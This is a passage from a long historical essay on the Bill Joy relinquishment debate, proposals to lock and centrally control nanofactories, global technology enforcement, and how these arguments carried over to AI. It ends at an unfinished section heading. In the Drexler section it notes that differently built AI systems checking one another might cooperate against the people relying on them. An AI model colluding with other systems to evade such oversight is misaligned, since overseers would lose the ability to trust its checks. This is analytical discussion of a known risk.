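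This does address small groups, but it measures average damage, and with a lethal replicator the worst single attack matters far more. The repair may also come too late, which is the same problem as with Bruns's comparison to open-source software. Joy told Reiss that the world was simply lucky that nobody had released a virus that erased people's disks.

### The Stanford symposium

On April 1, 2000, Joy met several of his critics at a Stanford symposium, organized by Douglas Hofstadter, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Between 700 and 800 people came. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart had forwarded the Foresight Institute's notice of the event and asked whether people would become collectively capable enough, soon enough.

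Ralph Merkle spoke for nanotechnology. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an account in The Integrity Papers by an attendee who plainly sympathized with Joy, paraphrases Merkle as saying that you have to get there first, because otherwise someone whose view of the world you dislike may. When Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, Merkle fudged his reply, according to the same account.

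Merkle was making Drexler's case for a leading force, which is about rival countries and doesn't answer the point about small groups. Racing to build the first assembler may even make that problem worse, because the country that builds it also produces the first designs that someone could steal. Joy's question was a good one, because if attackers have the advantage, being first protects a country only until someone else catches up.

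Merkle gave a better reply in his technical writing. He argued that designing a machine to replicate in a controlled environment is hard enough, without also giving it the adaptability that living things acquired over hundreds of millions of years. This is a strong answer to Joy's worry that gray goo could come from a "simple laboratory accident". The same difficulty would keep amateurs from building a replicator that could survive in the wild, but only until a professional published or lost a design.

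The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the most direct answer about small groups, in a talk included in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He compared the new technologies to dynamite. Anyone can learn to make explosives, and the knowledge spreads almost as if it reproduced itself, yet society has developed ways to cope with occasional bombings. He said an engineered disease might do considerable damage if released, but a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had created it. He put the chance of halting the technologies at essentially zero because they need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale, the same reason Joy had given for fearing them.

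The coronavirus pandemic was a fair test of the claim about mobilization. Researchers had vaccines in use within a year, faster than ever before, but the official death toll had reached nearly two million before most countries gave a single dose. Moravec's argument applies to a disease like that, which civilization can survive, but not to an attack that does most of its damage in a few weeks.

Late in the day, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up developing any software or hardware because it might cause harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. According to the attendee, Kurzweil conceded within half an hour that going full speed ahead with everything was probably naive.

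### Brown and Duguid on forecasts that leave out society

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had recently written a book on the social side of information technology, thought Joy had tunnel vision. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that forecasters extend a technology's present course and forget that people will react to it. For example, in 1940 the physicist R.M. Langer predicted household uranium power and cars with reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Thomas Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply. By his reasoning, there would have been 256 times as many people by 2000 and only nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

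Their best example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. European governments then put up legal barriers, protesters attacked seed companies in India, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, but faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn turned up where it shouldn't have.

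Joy's other critics, More and Kurzweil, had said that nobody could stop a profitable technology, but consumers and governments were stopping genetically modified food, at least in some places. Later events support both sides. Europe still grows very little modified food, but farmers elsewhere planted more than four times as much land with modified crops in 2019 as in 2000. As Drexler had warned in 1986, a determined society can give up a technology within its borders without much affecting the rest of the world.

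Brown and Duguid had tunnel vision of their own about robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, and reported that experts at a robotics conference had rated the chance of robots displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. In 2026, AI systems converse fluently in dozens of languages and write much of the world's new software. Their skepticism about forecasts held up much better for nanotechnology, which they described as still almost wholly on the drawing board.

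They also pointed out that nothing replicates on its own. Early replicators would be fragile and depend on special conditions that people could control. Laboratories watch one another, and the networks that spread computer viruses also distribute the fixes, so there is good reason to expect that researchers would notice an accident and contain it.

Brown and Duguid answered Joy's point about small groups poorly. They quoted his sentence about the empowerment of "extreme individuals", but wrote that he was more worried about technology getting out of control than about malicious people using it. In a footnote, they conceded that people who cut themselves off from social networks, as Kaczynski did, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy had asked whether such people could become a threat to society as a whole. Brown and Duguid wanted radically new institutions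 but did not describe one, so they were no more specific than he was.

Other critics thought Joy was claiming to know too much. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people still can't agree on whether cars have been good for society, so they can't decide in advance which technologies to forgo. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil agreed with Dertouzos's conclusion but not his reasons. Ignorance of the consequences is a good argument against a confident ban, but it is also a reason to go slowly when a mistake might be permanent. Glenn Reynolds, in an article that the Foresight Institute passed on to its readers, suggested that the problem might be too little technology, since dangerous uses might have the advantage mainly in the early days. That would be a reason to get through that period quickly, provided that defense eventually gains the advantage.

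### The campaign against nanoparticles

In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian organization that had earlier campaigned against sterile seeds, began calling for an actual moratorium, mostly on manufactured nanoparticles rather than molecular manufacturing. It wanted to halt the use of these particles until governments had rules for handling them. Its report *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, asked governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately. Very small particles can get into cells and organs, and familiar substances can behave differently at that size. Companies were already putting such particles into sunscreens, and few people had studied their effects. The group also opposed molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory, until society had assessed it, but industry's concern was the demands about nanoparticles.

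Nanoparticles don't copy themselves, so the amount in the environment stops growing once factories stop releasing them. Joy's main reason for relinquishment doesn't apply to them, so ordinary chemical regulation might be enough. In 2003 Kurzweil told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that existing rules for foods, drugs and other materials could deal with them. That year, British newspapers confused nanoparticles with self-replicating machines when they reported that Prince Charles feared gray goo. He later said he had never used the expression.

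In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a study of nanotechnology that the British government had requested. They saw no case for a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials, but they were more cautious than Kurzweil in finding gaps in the existing rules. They wanted regulators to treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, even if it was already familiar in larger pieces. They also recommended that factories and laboratories avoid releasing nanoparticles as far as possible until more was known, and that nobody use free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.

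This was sensible advice about particles. But the academies discussed assemblers only briefly and skeptically, as Open Philanthropy later noted, so their rejection of a moratorium has almost no bearing on Joy's proposal.

### Joy's later positions

Joy kept speaking about the dangers but never produced a full program. According to the Foresight Institute, at a debate in February 2001 he repeated a rabbi's suggestion that nanotechnology might be declared not kosher and that the pope might make it a mortal sin. He added that most people at Sun didn't think like that. The chemist James Heath, also on the panel, called nanobots science fiction.

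By late 2003 Joy had left Sun and written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the world no longer needed after September 11. The second was about what to do, and he held it back because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions. He told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay. He did not want the government to enforce relinquishment, because he thought centralized strategies didn't work. He said that scientists should instead police themselves under something like a Hippocratic oath, and that it would take a "catastrophe" to make them accept this.

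Self-policing can reduce the dangerous knowledge that laboratories produce, and this part of Joy's proposal is sensible. But it depends on nearly every laboratory in every country taking part, and Joy had by then dropped the inspections meant to check that they did.

In October 2005, Joy and Kurzweil published *A recipe for destruction* (2005) in the New York Times. American scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had put its full genome online. Joy and Kurzweil called this a mistake. In an extract on Boing Boing (2005), they argue that making the virus from its genome would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a design, because it needs no plutonium or enriched uranium. They wanted scientific organizations to agree internationally to limit such publications. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop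 defenses against viruses, in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*.

Here Joy finally named specific knowledge he wanted to restrict, and his best-known opponent agreed with him. This suggests that the two had disagreed in 2000 mainly because Joy had left out the details. The case also shows the limits of restricting knowledge, since the genome was already public and researchers could use it to prepare for the next pandemic as well as to start one.

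Joy had meanwhile become a venture capitalist. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang 2006), he said his firm had raised $200 million for defenses against pandemics and biological attack, including antiviral drugs, rapid diagnostics and vaccines that were quick to manufacture. It had set aside another $100 million for new materials, and he spoke warmly of carbon nanotubes. He still wanted limits on access to pathogen data, but he did not expect humanity to go extinct this century.

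Joy also expanded on the idea of insurance, which he had suggested to the Foresight Institute in 2000. He now wanted it to replace much of regulation by making the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. But in a footnote to his own essay, he had cited David Forrest's argument that no developer could ever bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, and had concluded that only government regulation was left.

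### The essay a quarter of a century later

Some of Joy's forecasts have held up better than others. Molecular electronics did not become enormously lucrative within the decade, and conventional silicon chips improved for far longer than he had expected in 1998. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020. Many of his critics thought his guess that machines might match human intelligence by 2030 was wild, but it looks much more reasonable now. People who want to pause AI development have taken up some of his arguments.

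Genetics has come closest to what Joy feared. In 2018 a small Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company, at a cost of about $100,000. The team had expert members and a university laboratory, so the work still took more than knowledge alone. No small group is known to have caused mass deaths with a self-replicating technology. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at an American army laboratory. If so, he got his material from a government program of the sort that inspectors can find.

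The clearest recent example of relinquishment also comes from biology. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward such organisms, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support the work. Their proposal covered only the bacteria, which were probably at least a decade away, and left related research with medical uses alone. Few people had money at stake in the bacteria themselves, while a great many had money at stake in the fields where Joy asked for restraint.

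## A central authority for nanofactories: the 2003 proposal

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder agreed with Joy that unrestricted molecular manufacturing would be extremely dangerous, and with his critics that giving it up would not work. In December 2002 they founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to look for an approach between these two extremes. The center's announcement (2003) describes Treder, its president, as a business professional with a background in managing technology and communications companies. Phoenix, the research director, worked on the design of nanofactories.

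In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, published in January 2003 and revised that December, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed that a central authority control what every nanofactory in the world could make. Almost anyone could then own a factory, and most of its products would need no more regulation than ordinary goods do.

Reynolds had compared policies on a single scale, from prohibition to light regulation. Phoenix and Treder thought this mixed up the danger of the factories with the danger of their products. A nanofactory that accepts any design can build weapons, gray goo and more nanofactories, while a car made in one is about as dangerous as any other car. So the authority could concentrate on the factories and treat most products much as governments already treat cars, knives and nail guns.

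### A lock on every factory

The factory would be about the size of a microwave oven. Its fabricators would draw their power from the factory, so they couldn't work outside it. All orders would pass through one interface, where engineers could install the restrictions.

The simplest restriction is to limit the factory to a fixed list of safe designs, rather like the programs in Drexler's limited assemblers. Phoenix and Treder thought this would be fairly reliable but not very useful, and that someone might open the factory and reprogram it. They preferred a permanent connection to a central controller. The factory would need the controller's permission for every job and would build only designs from a central library.

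Digital signatures would keep out all other designs. The library would use a secret key to compute a signature for each design, and every factory would hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Changing a single instruction in a design would make its signature invalid. Someone who copied everything in a factory's memory still couldn't sign a design for a weapon.

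The factory would also report its condition continually. If someone tried to open it, the controller would be alerted at once, and Phoenix and Treder expected the police to arrest the person immediately. A factory that lost its connection would disable itself permanently, so a thief couldn't avoid the alarm by unplugging the cable. If anyone discovered a security flaw in a model, the authority could remotely shut down every factory of that model. The authority could also use the cable to locate each factory and apply local laws.

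Permanent disabling would mean that an ordinary network failure could destroy factories. If a hurricane cut a region's cables, the region would lose all its factories just when people needed them to make emergency supplies, a use Phoenix and Treder counted among the technology's main benefits. A grace period of a few days would solve this, but it would also give a thief that long to work on the machine undisturbed.

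### Why designers would work with blocks

To let inventors create new products without learning how to make new factories, Phoenix and Treder proposed that they design with ready-made blocks. Each block would be 1,000 atoms on a side and contain a billion atoms. If the blocks were diamond, each would be about 0.18 micrometers across, several times smaller than a bacterium, and a one-kilogram product would contain about 50,000 trillion of them. A block could hold a tiny motor or a computer, so inventors could still make almost anything, including robots.

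Phoenix and Treder argued that blocks of this size would be too big to handle individual molecules or take part in biochemistry. An inventor could not use them to make a new kind of nanofactory if no block contained machinery for mechanochemistry (forming chemical bonds by mechanically moving molecules into place).

The rule is useful only if inventors choose from approved blocks and can't change what is inside them, because the size of the blocks provides little protection by itself. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (2003), Phoenix wrote that a single block would be big enough to contain an assembler. Drexler's 1986 estimate for a whole replicator was also a billion atoms.

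Even then, large parts can do fine work. A scanning tunneling microscope is much bigger than a block, yet it can place individual atoms because its tip is sharp and its motors are precise. Someone might try the same with the corner of a diamond block. The authority would therefore have to restrict precise motion and sharp surfaces as well as the contents of the blocks. Phoenix and Treder did want careful control, even during design, of any product that could manipulate chemicals or nanoscale parts. But precise motors have many harmless uses, so the authority would face more hard cases than the simple rule implies.

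The block rule also would not stop someone from designing an ordinary weapon, because a small armed drone, for example, needs no chemistry. Phoenix and Treder left such designs to the approval process, in which software would check a design's stored energy, power, mechanical strength and computing ability.

### From an inventor's design to a home factory

Suppose an engineer in Nairobi wants to make a cheap water filter. In her design program, she can use only approved blocks and can't specify anything smaller. If the smallest hole she can leave is one missing block, it will be about 0.18 micrometers across, small enough to stop most bacteria but too large to stop many viruses. To catch viruses, she would need a new type of block with finer holes. Specialists would have to assess that new capability before adding it to the program, so she settles for a filter that stops most bacteria.

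The software checks the design automatically. While the product is still in development, the controller lets only its designer make it, and she can build, test and change a prototype within hours. A more powerful product would require her to have an engineering certificate, but children could use simpler programs to build robots, much as they do with Lego.

She then submits the filter for approval. Many simple products would need only the automated check, but people will drink this water, so reviewers examine whether the filter is safe and works. She decides whether to charge for the design or give it away. Governments can restrict where people may make the filter. The library then signs the file and puts it in a worldwide catalog.

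A family in Lima orders the filter. Their factory sends a request, and the controller checks the factory's location, any payment due and any special conditions, which for a medical tool might include a doctor's request. The factory receives the design, verifies the signature and builds the filter. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, guessed that raw materials for home-made electronics would cost about a dollar a pound, and a filter would presumably cost no more.

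The family could order a second nanofactory in the same way. It would have the same lock as the first, so the authority could let people copy factories without limit.

### Why Phoenix and Treder wanted an international authority

Phoenix and Treder opposed a monopoly by any country, group of countries or company. They told the futurist Jamais Cascio, a member of the center's task force, in an interview that a medium-sized country would become a superpower if it alone had the technology, and could become the only superpower if it was ruthless enough. Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, also quotes them as saying that abuse would be a serious danger even if only a thousand people or groups had access and the other six billion were at their mercy.

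They were equally opposed to letting every country develop the technology for itself. Treder thought that nanofactories would spread to more countries than nuclear weapons had, and that no country would know how many weapons its neighbors could make overnight. He also worried that rival groups within countries might bring repeated coups and civil wars. Phoenix wrote that once weapons or unrestricted factories had spread, the only way to stop guerrillas from using them would be to inspect "literally every cubic millimeter" or watch whole populations continuously.

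Phoenix therefore suggested that the safest course might be a single international project, followed by wide distribution of restricted factories. He and Treder wanted to share the first factory because the second would be much easier to develop. If people saw others getting cheap medicine, computers and clean water that they couldn't have, they would steal the technology, break its restrictions or develop their own. Phoenix compared this with access to medicines, since the United States had recently blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization to get affordable drugs to poor countries.

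Phoenix's earlier paper, *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002), was more specific about smuggling. He imagined a tabletop factory that weighed about two pounds and could copy itself using less than a dollar's worth of methanol. A small factory could make a bigger one, and a big one could make thousands of copies, so he thought no border control could stop the trade. The legal factories would have to be good enough that few people wanted an illegal one, and make some products with almost no taxes or royalties.

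Wide sharing would probably remove much of the civilian demand for illegal factories, since most people want the goods rather than the machinery. It would do little to reduce military demand, because the restrictions would prohibit what militaries want to build.

### Security, commerce and free goods

Phoenix opposed having one kind of organization run the whole system. He drew on the writer Jane Jacobs, who had argued that soldiers and officials live by one set of moral rules and traders by another, and that mixing the two produces a "monstrous moral hybrid". Phoenix added a third set of rules for people who share information. Mutantti's Finnish blog post *Kolme systeemiä* (2005) quotes a later version in which he and Treder call the three systems taking, trading and sharing.

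| Function | Its work under the plan | Rules Phoenix thought suited it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stop dangerous products and illegal factories | Use force, deceive when necessary, refuse to trade |
| Commerce | Pay for development and sell convenient products | Be honest and efficient, never use force |
| Sharing | Design useful products and give them away | Publish everything, work with strangers, ignore ownership |

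Phoenix gave examples of each system causing trouble outside its proper field. American companies once sent violent men to break strikes. The Soviet Union ran its economy by rules that suit an army, and he thought this was a large part of why it fell. Companies have no duty to people who can't pay, so he expected volunteers to supply most humanitarian products, as programmers had supplied the free operating system Linux.

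His model for combining the functions was the internet, which a government agency created and companies and volunteers then extended. In an earlier sketch, the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology*, he and Robert Chappell proposed an organization with three branches. Each branch would work out its own position on a question, and the three would then negotiate a compromise. The security branch would include representatives of all the major industrial countries. The organization would inspect military programs, certify products and developers, and settle conflicts between business, security and humanitarian needs.

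Phoenix gave more thought than most people in the debate to who would be in charge. But he did not say what would happen if the branches failed to agree, or whether the security branch could act alone in an emergency. Since he expected some emergencies to require quick and forceful action, the security branch would probably make many of the most important decisions.

### One broken factory

Phoenix and Treder acknowledged the danger that someone could defeat the lock, build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. By their figures, a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour, so by the end of the day a criminal could have the few dozen needed to start a black market.

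The more people own factories, the more reliable the lock has to be. Suppose a billion households each own one, and the chance that someone breaks the lock on a given factory and escapes arrest is one in 100 million per year. About ten unrestricted factories would appear each year. For a 90% chance of having none in ten years, the authority would have to reduce the annual chance to about one in 100 billion per factory.

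Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable". They pointed to the encryption in smart cards and mobile phones, and to the copy protection that companies were about to introduce for music and films. But hackers had already broken the encryption on DVDs in 1999. In 2010 others worked out the secret key with which Sony signed software for its PlayStation 3, because Sony had used the same number in every signature instead of a new random one each time. Anyone with the nanofactory library's key could sign a weapon design that every factory in the world would accept.

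A nanofactory would be much better protected than a games console, because the alarm would go off while the thief was still at work. A hacker who failed to crack a DVD faced no consequences, but a failed attempt on a nanofactory could lead to prison. That risk should deter hobbyists and most criminals, but it would do little to deter a government, which controls the local police and could take its time dismantling a factory.

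Cascio himself made the comparison with copy protection, which he said stops ordinary people from copying a film for a friend but does little to stop pirates who sell thousands of copies on the street. Phoenix and Treder replied that it was too early to dismiss all regulation from above, and that the world would need both central rules and efforts from below. They rejected an outright ban on private factories, calling it "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive".

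By then they seem to have become less confident in restrictions. Cascio suggested letting many people study the technology openly and develop defenses. They replied to him that if illegal factories were already available, openness probably wouldn't add much danger and would certainly help people respond. In 2003 they had called an unregulated nanofactory "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands". The two positions are consistent only if restrictions either work almost perfectly or hardly matter, and their plan depended on the first.

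### The power to approve products

The authority would know what every household made, and could stop any household from making anything. This power might not seem oppressive while people could still buy goods elsewhere. But if home factories replaced most ordinary industry, a family without permission to use one could have no other way to get goods.

Even honest officials would have to decide questions that have little to do with safety. In an early sketch, Phoenix asks whether people should be able to make mind-altering drugs, and then about birth control. Governments disagree strongly about both. Phoenix and Treder's plan would let each government restrict products in its own territory. This would avoid forcing one moral code on everyone, but it would also give a dictatorship a very effective way to deny its opponents printing equipment and radios.

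Under the 2003 proposal, software would approve most products, leaving people to concentrate on the few risky ones. Most individual decisions would have low stakes, so a mistake about one product would not endanger the whole system. The commercial and sharing groups would also resist a security branch that tried to restrict everything.

Only the security branch would have weapons, which could make it hard to restrain. The division of powers could still work, since American presidents usually obey the courts even though the courts have no army. But Phoenix thought a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers to use force on "random people or property", and he accepted deception as one of its working rules. The other branches would have trouble supervising an organization that was entitled to deceive people and was their main source of information about threats. Phoenix wrote that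 it was crucial for this force to be incorruptible, and hoped that rules such as refusing to trade would help. Such rules might prevent bribery, but members of the force may still seek power for themselves.

### Phoenix and Drexler turn from accidents to weapons

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe exponential manufacturing* in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that nanofactories can provide cheap, rapidly growing production without tiny self-copying machines, and that nanofactories can't move about, live on natural materials or evolve. They wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous free-roaming replicator, which industry would have no reason to build.

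The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) publicized the paper as reassurance. But Phoenix and Drexler also wrote that weapons would be easier to build than gray goo and more likely to attract money, so the main danger was military competition. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines, which he had done more than anyone to start in 1986, had distracted people from this danger.

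Freitas and Merkle had already given good reasons to think an accident unlikely, and replacing replicators with nanofactories makes one even less likely. The change offers much less protection against someone who wants to build gray goo. In 2002 Phoenix noted that people write computer viruses for fun, and in 2014 he still thought that someone would eventually try to build it.

The paper also points to the weakest part of the 2003 plan. A lock on home factories mostly restrains private owners, but states are the most likely to build advanced weapons. Phoenix and Treder wrote that national security would "demand limits" on what weapons people could produce, but they did not explain how an authority would stop armies from keeping unrestricted factories.

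### Getting governments to agree before a race

Governments would have to accept the authority before any of them had a large program of its own. Phoenix recognized that a country with an established program would be less likely to join an international one. He thought it would be hard to persuade military and political leaders to give up some control in order to keep some.

His main answer was to start early. In 2003 he estimated that a successful program might cost billions of dollars and take several years. A decade later it might cost only $100 million, which many companies and countries could afford, and the technology would then be almost impossible to control. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, Treder warned that an international body might take as long as twenty years to create. Phoenix thought nanofactories might arrive in as little as ten, so governments could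 already have been a decade late in starting.

Phoenix and Treder could also offer governments cheap or free goods, such as water filters, and relief from the expense of a race. But a government worried about arms-race instability would still need to know that its rivals were not secretly building unrestricted factories. It would want inspections at least as thorough as those Gubrud proposed, starting before the first factory was built.

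Few governments would accept such inspections for a technology that prominent scientists called impossible. Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that it was unclear how effective policy research could be without more agreement about whether the technology was feasible. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a later chapter on the same dangers, Treder and Phoenix wrote more cautiously that some form of international regulation "may be required".

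Phoenix later changed his mind about who should develop the technology. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) reports that he by then thought hobbyists and academics working in the open would be safer than a secret government project. They would progress gradually, with no military component, and no country would be likely to get far enough ahead to frighten the others. He believed hobbyists with good initial support might make structures a thousandth of a millimeter across within five years, though not a nanofactory. He still thought attack would be much easier than defense.

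Phoenix's new view deals with the problem of a race better than the 2003 plan did, but it gives up much of what made that plan work. If thousands of hobbyists know how to build a nanofactory, an inventor who dislikes the central library can build one without a lock. Phoenix suggested that experts should first consider whether the technology was too dangerous to develop in this way. He estimated that, unless a secret project existed, the world was spending only about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, so there was at least no hurry.

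### Hughes's case for global enforcement

James Hughes, who had wanted transhumanists to embrace democratic government, thought the world needed an authority that could use force. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) took Joy's fears seriously but considered a ban unworkable. He welcomed professional codes such as the Foresight guidelines because they could gain time, but argued that international agencies would eventually have to inspect laboratories and punish violators with measures ranging from economic sanctions to military action.

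Hughes cited Phoenix and Treder's restricted nanofactory as an example of building safety into a machine. He compared it closely to a 2005 proposal by George Church of Harvard for similar controls on machines that make DNA. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and a program that blocked dangerous germs. Manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA now check orders for dangerous sequences, but governments have never created an authority to control all the machines.

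Hughes acknowledged that existing arms control worked badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency had made only slight progress, and the United Nations could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate. The United States and Russia had refused to allow each other anytime, anywhere inspections of nuclear sites. He thought even such inspections were becoming useless, because dangerous research could be done in very small laboratories. He therefore wanted automated monitoring, including Freitas's heat-sensing satellites and a system modeled on the World Health Organization's network for detecting epidemics.

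Hughes's case for democracy was partly practical. He thought the worst threats would come from secret military programs and from groups hiding in closed countries. In an open society, unions, journalists and campaigners can report suspicious activity, which makes inspection much easier. This is a good reason to want more democracies, but his agencies would also have to control dictatorships, some of which would help govern the agencies. China and Russia, like the United States, Britain and France, can veto military action by the UN Security Council. Hughes hoped a worldwide political movement would force governments and companies to give way, but he did not describe how it would succeed in countries that ban such movements.

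Hughes expected "techno-libertarians" to see his system as little better than a ban on research, because they considered a free market the best and safest source of progress. Max More had by then formulated a "proactionary principle", which puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology and requires them to count the benefits that would be lost. Hughes replied that most innovation in the 20th century had come from large, regulated academic, corporate and military laboratories rather than from garages. He also argued that public money for safety research could speed up innovation more than the rules slowed it down.

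A libertarian could answer that those laboratories worked under many different governments. When President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, scientists in Britain and Singapore continued their work, and Americans could see what they might be missing. If a single world regulator made a similar mistake, nobody could legally continue the work elsewhere.

Hughes argued more convincingly that companies have little reason to invest in defenses against a hypothetical apocalypse. Even a multibillion-dollar American program, he noted, had failed to interest drug companies in treatments for biological weapons. But governments could pay for defenses without creating a world regulator, and many libertarians already accept national defense as a proper job for the state.

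## How the nanotechnology arguments were applied to AI

Nobody built a nanofactory for an international authority to control, but AI did arrive, and people had been applying the same arguments to it since the 1980s. The arguments needed little adaptation because the first books and papers on molecular manufacturing already discussed thinking machines.

### AI in the early nanotechnology texts

In the foreword to Drexler's 1986 book, Marvin Minsky wrote that assemblers might build intelligent machines from trillions of tiny processors. He thought only two earlier inventions, language and writing, had changed how people think as much as AI might. Drexler also expected AI to help nanotechnology, since automated systems could design machines too complicated for human engineers. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, people at the institute's meetings had argued since the 1989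 conference about whether nanotechnology or AI would come first.

Drexler feared AI for much the same reason he feared assemblers, because it would let rulers do without their subjects. He also thought people could get trustworthy results from AI by having several differently built systems check one another. As with his redundant bridge cables, this depends on independent failures. If three systems fail independently and each misses a dangerous plan one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one program, they may all miss it one time in ten. Unlike cables, intelligent systems might also cooperate against the people relying on them.

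In his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud wrote that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers turned out to be unworkable. Historians of the field often credit the paper with the first use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence, whether or not they are conscious.

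He argued that human labor limited how fast countries could develop and build weapons during the Cold War. People got tired, made mistakes, went home at night and sometimes resisted being sent into senseless wars. A government could copy a trained machine without spending 20 years educating each copy. Once machines ran the mines, the factories and the army, the system could build more of itself and would start as soon as someone gave the order.

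Gubrud noted that ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, which weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. If assemblers copy themselves every 15 minutes, a country that starts an hour late is behind by 16 to 1. If an automated industry takes a year to double, a country that starts an hour late is behind by less than a hundredth of 1%, and it has to start four years late to be behind by 16 to 1. AI without assemblers would therefore give rivals much more time to respond to a buildup of tanks or missiles. They might have less time to respond to a new cyberweapon, since nobody has to manufacture it.

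He thought the worst case was for both technologies to arrive together. He expected the world to cope better if assemblers came early, because people could get used to self-replicating industry before AI sped everything up. If assemblers came late, AI systems could already design things for them to build, and the change would probably be too fast to control.

### Yudkowsky's plan to build AI first

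Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then about 20, found Gubrud's paper convincing but wanted the opposite order. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) cites the paper among his reasons for expecting nanotechnology to lead quickly to war. By "the Singularity" he meant creating an intelligence greater than any human's. He proposed reaching it with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself, becoming better at redesign each time.

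He estimated that, without intervention, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. For AI to come first, his supporters would have to bring it forward by at least ten years. He set a target of 2010 but preferred 2005. Copying human minds into computers was a possible alternative, but he estimated that it would arrive in 2040, which would be too late. In an early statement quoted in the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving.

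The plan was to release the basic design as open-source software and attract an industry to it. The first product would be an AI that helped programmers find errors, and it would pay for further work. As of 2026, his forecast of that product looks much better than his dates. He also wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it by moving the project to Australia or China.

In July 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute, and he soon dropped the open-source approach in favor of a small private team. Yudkowsky's email of January 2001 gives the clearest account of why he was in a hurry. He was answering John Marlow, apparently the same man who later proposed the superswarm, who supported nanotechnology but not an AI brighter than people. The reply depends on four premises:

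1. Nobody can prevent AI forever, because the world's networked computers were already powerful enough to run one.
2. Nanotechnology would end in a short war, because it favors attack and removes the conditions that had prevented nuclear war.
3. A friendly AI would make nanotechnology easier to survive. Nanotechnology would not make AI any safer, and its enormously powerful computers would let someone create an AI by brute force, without understanding it.
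4. It is possible to build a friendly AI, and the first group to build an AI might manage it. Yudkowsky thought he knew how.

He concluded that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities: that AI comes first, that friendly AI is possible, and that the first builders get it right. If these are 40%, 80% and 60%, the chance of survival is about 19%. A crash program that raises the first to 60% would raise the total to about 29%. But if the hurry also cuts the builders' chance of getting it right to 40%, the total falls back to 19%. Under this formula, racing improves the odds only if it does little harm to the quality of the work.

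It also assumes that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky himself had given a reason to doubt this. In an email of July 2000, he suggested that the first products might cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram, with prices falling tenfold every year or so. At that rate, a material that starts at a million dollars a gram would take about nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram. That is still a short time for diplomacy, though much longer than the few hours in Gubrud's example.

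If nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky wanted to have plans ready for survival stations in space. He thought it would be even more effective to have a seed AI already designed, which could run on the new computers and make up for its lack of intelligence with speed. This seed AI resembles the brute-force AI he listed as a danger in 2001. In the earlier plan, he said people could not afford to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. Yudkowsky (2001) was much pickier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out to design an AI with benevolent goals.

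By 2010 no one was close to building an assembler. AI came first without anyone having to outrace nanotechnology. Had the plan succeeded, it would have needlessly rushed what he later considered the most dangerous step in history.

### Bostrom's ranking of the dangers

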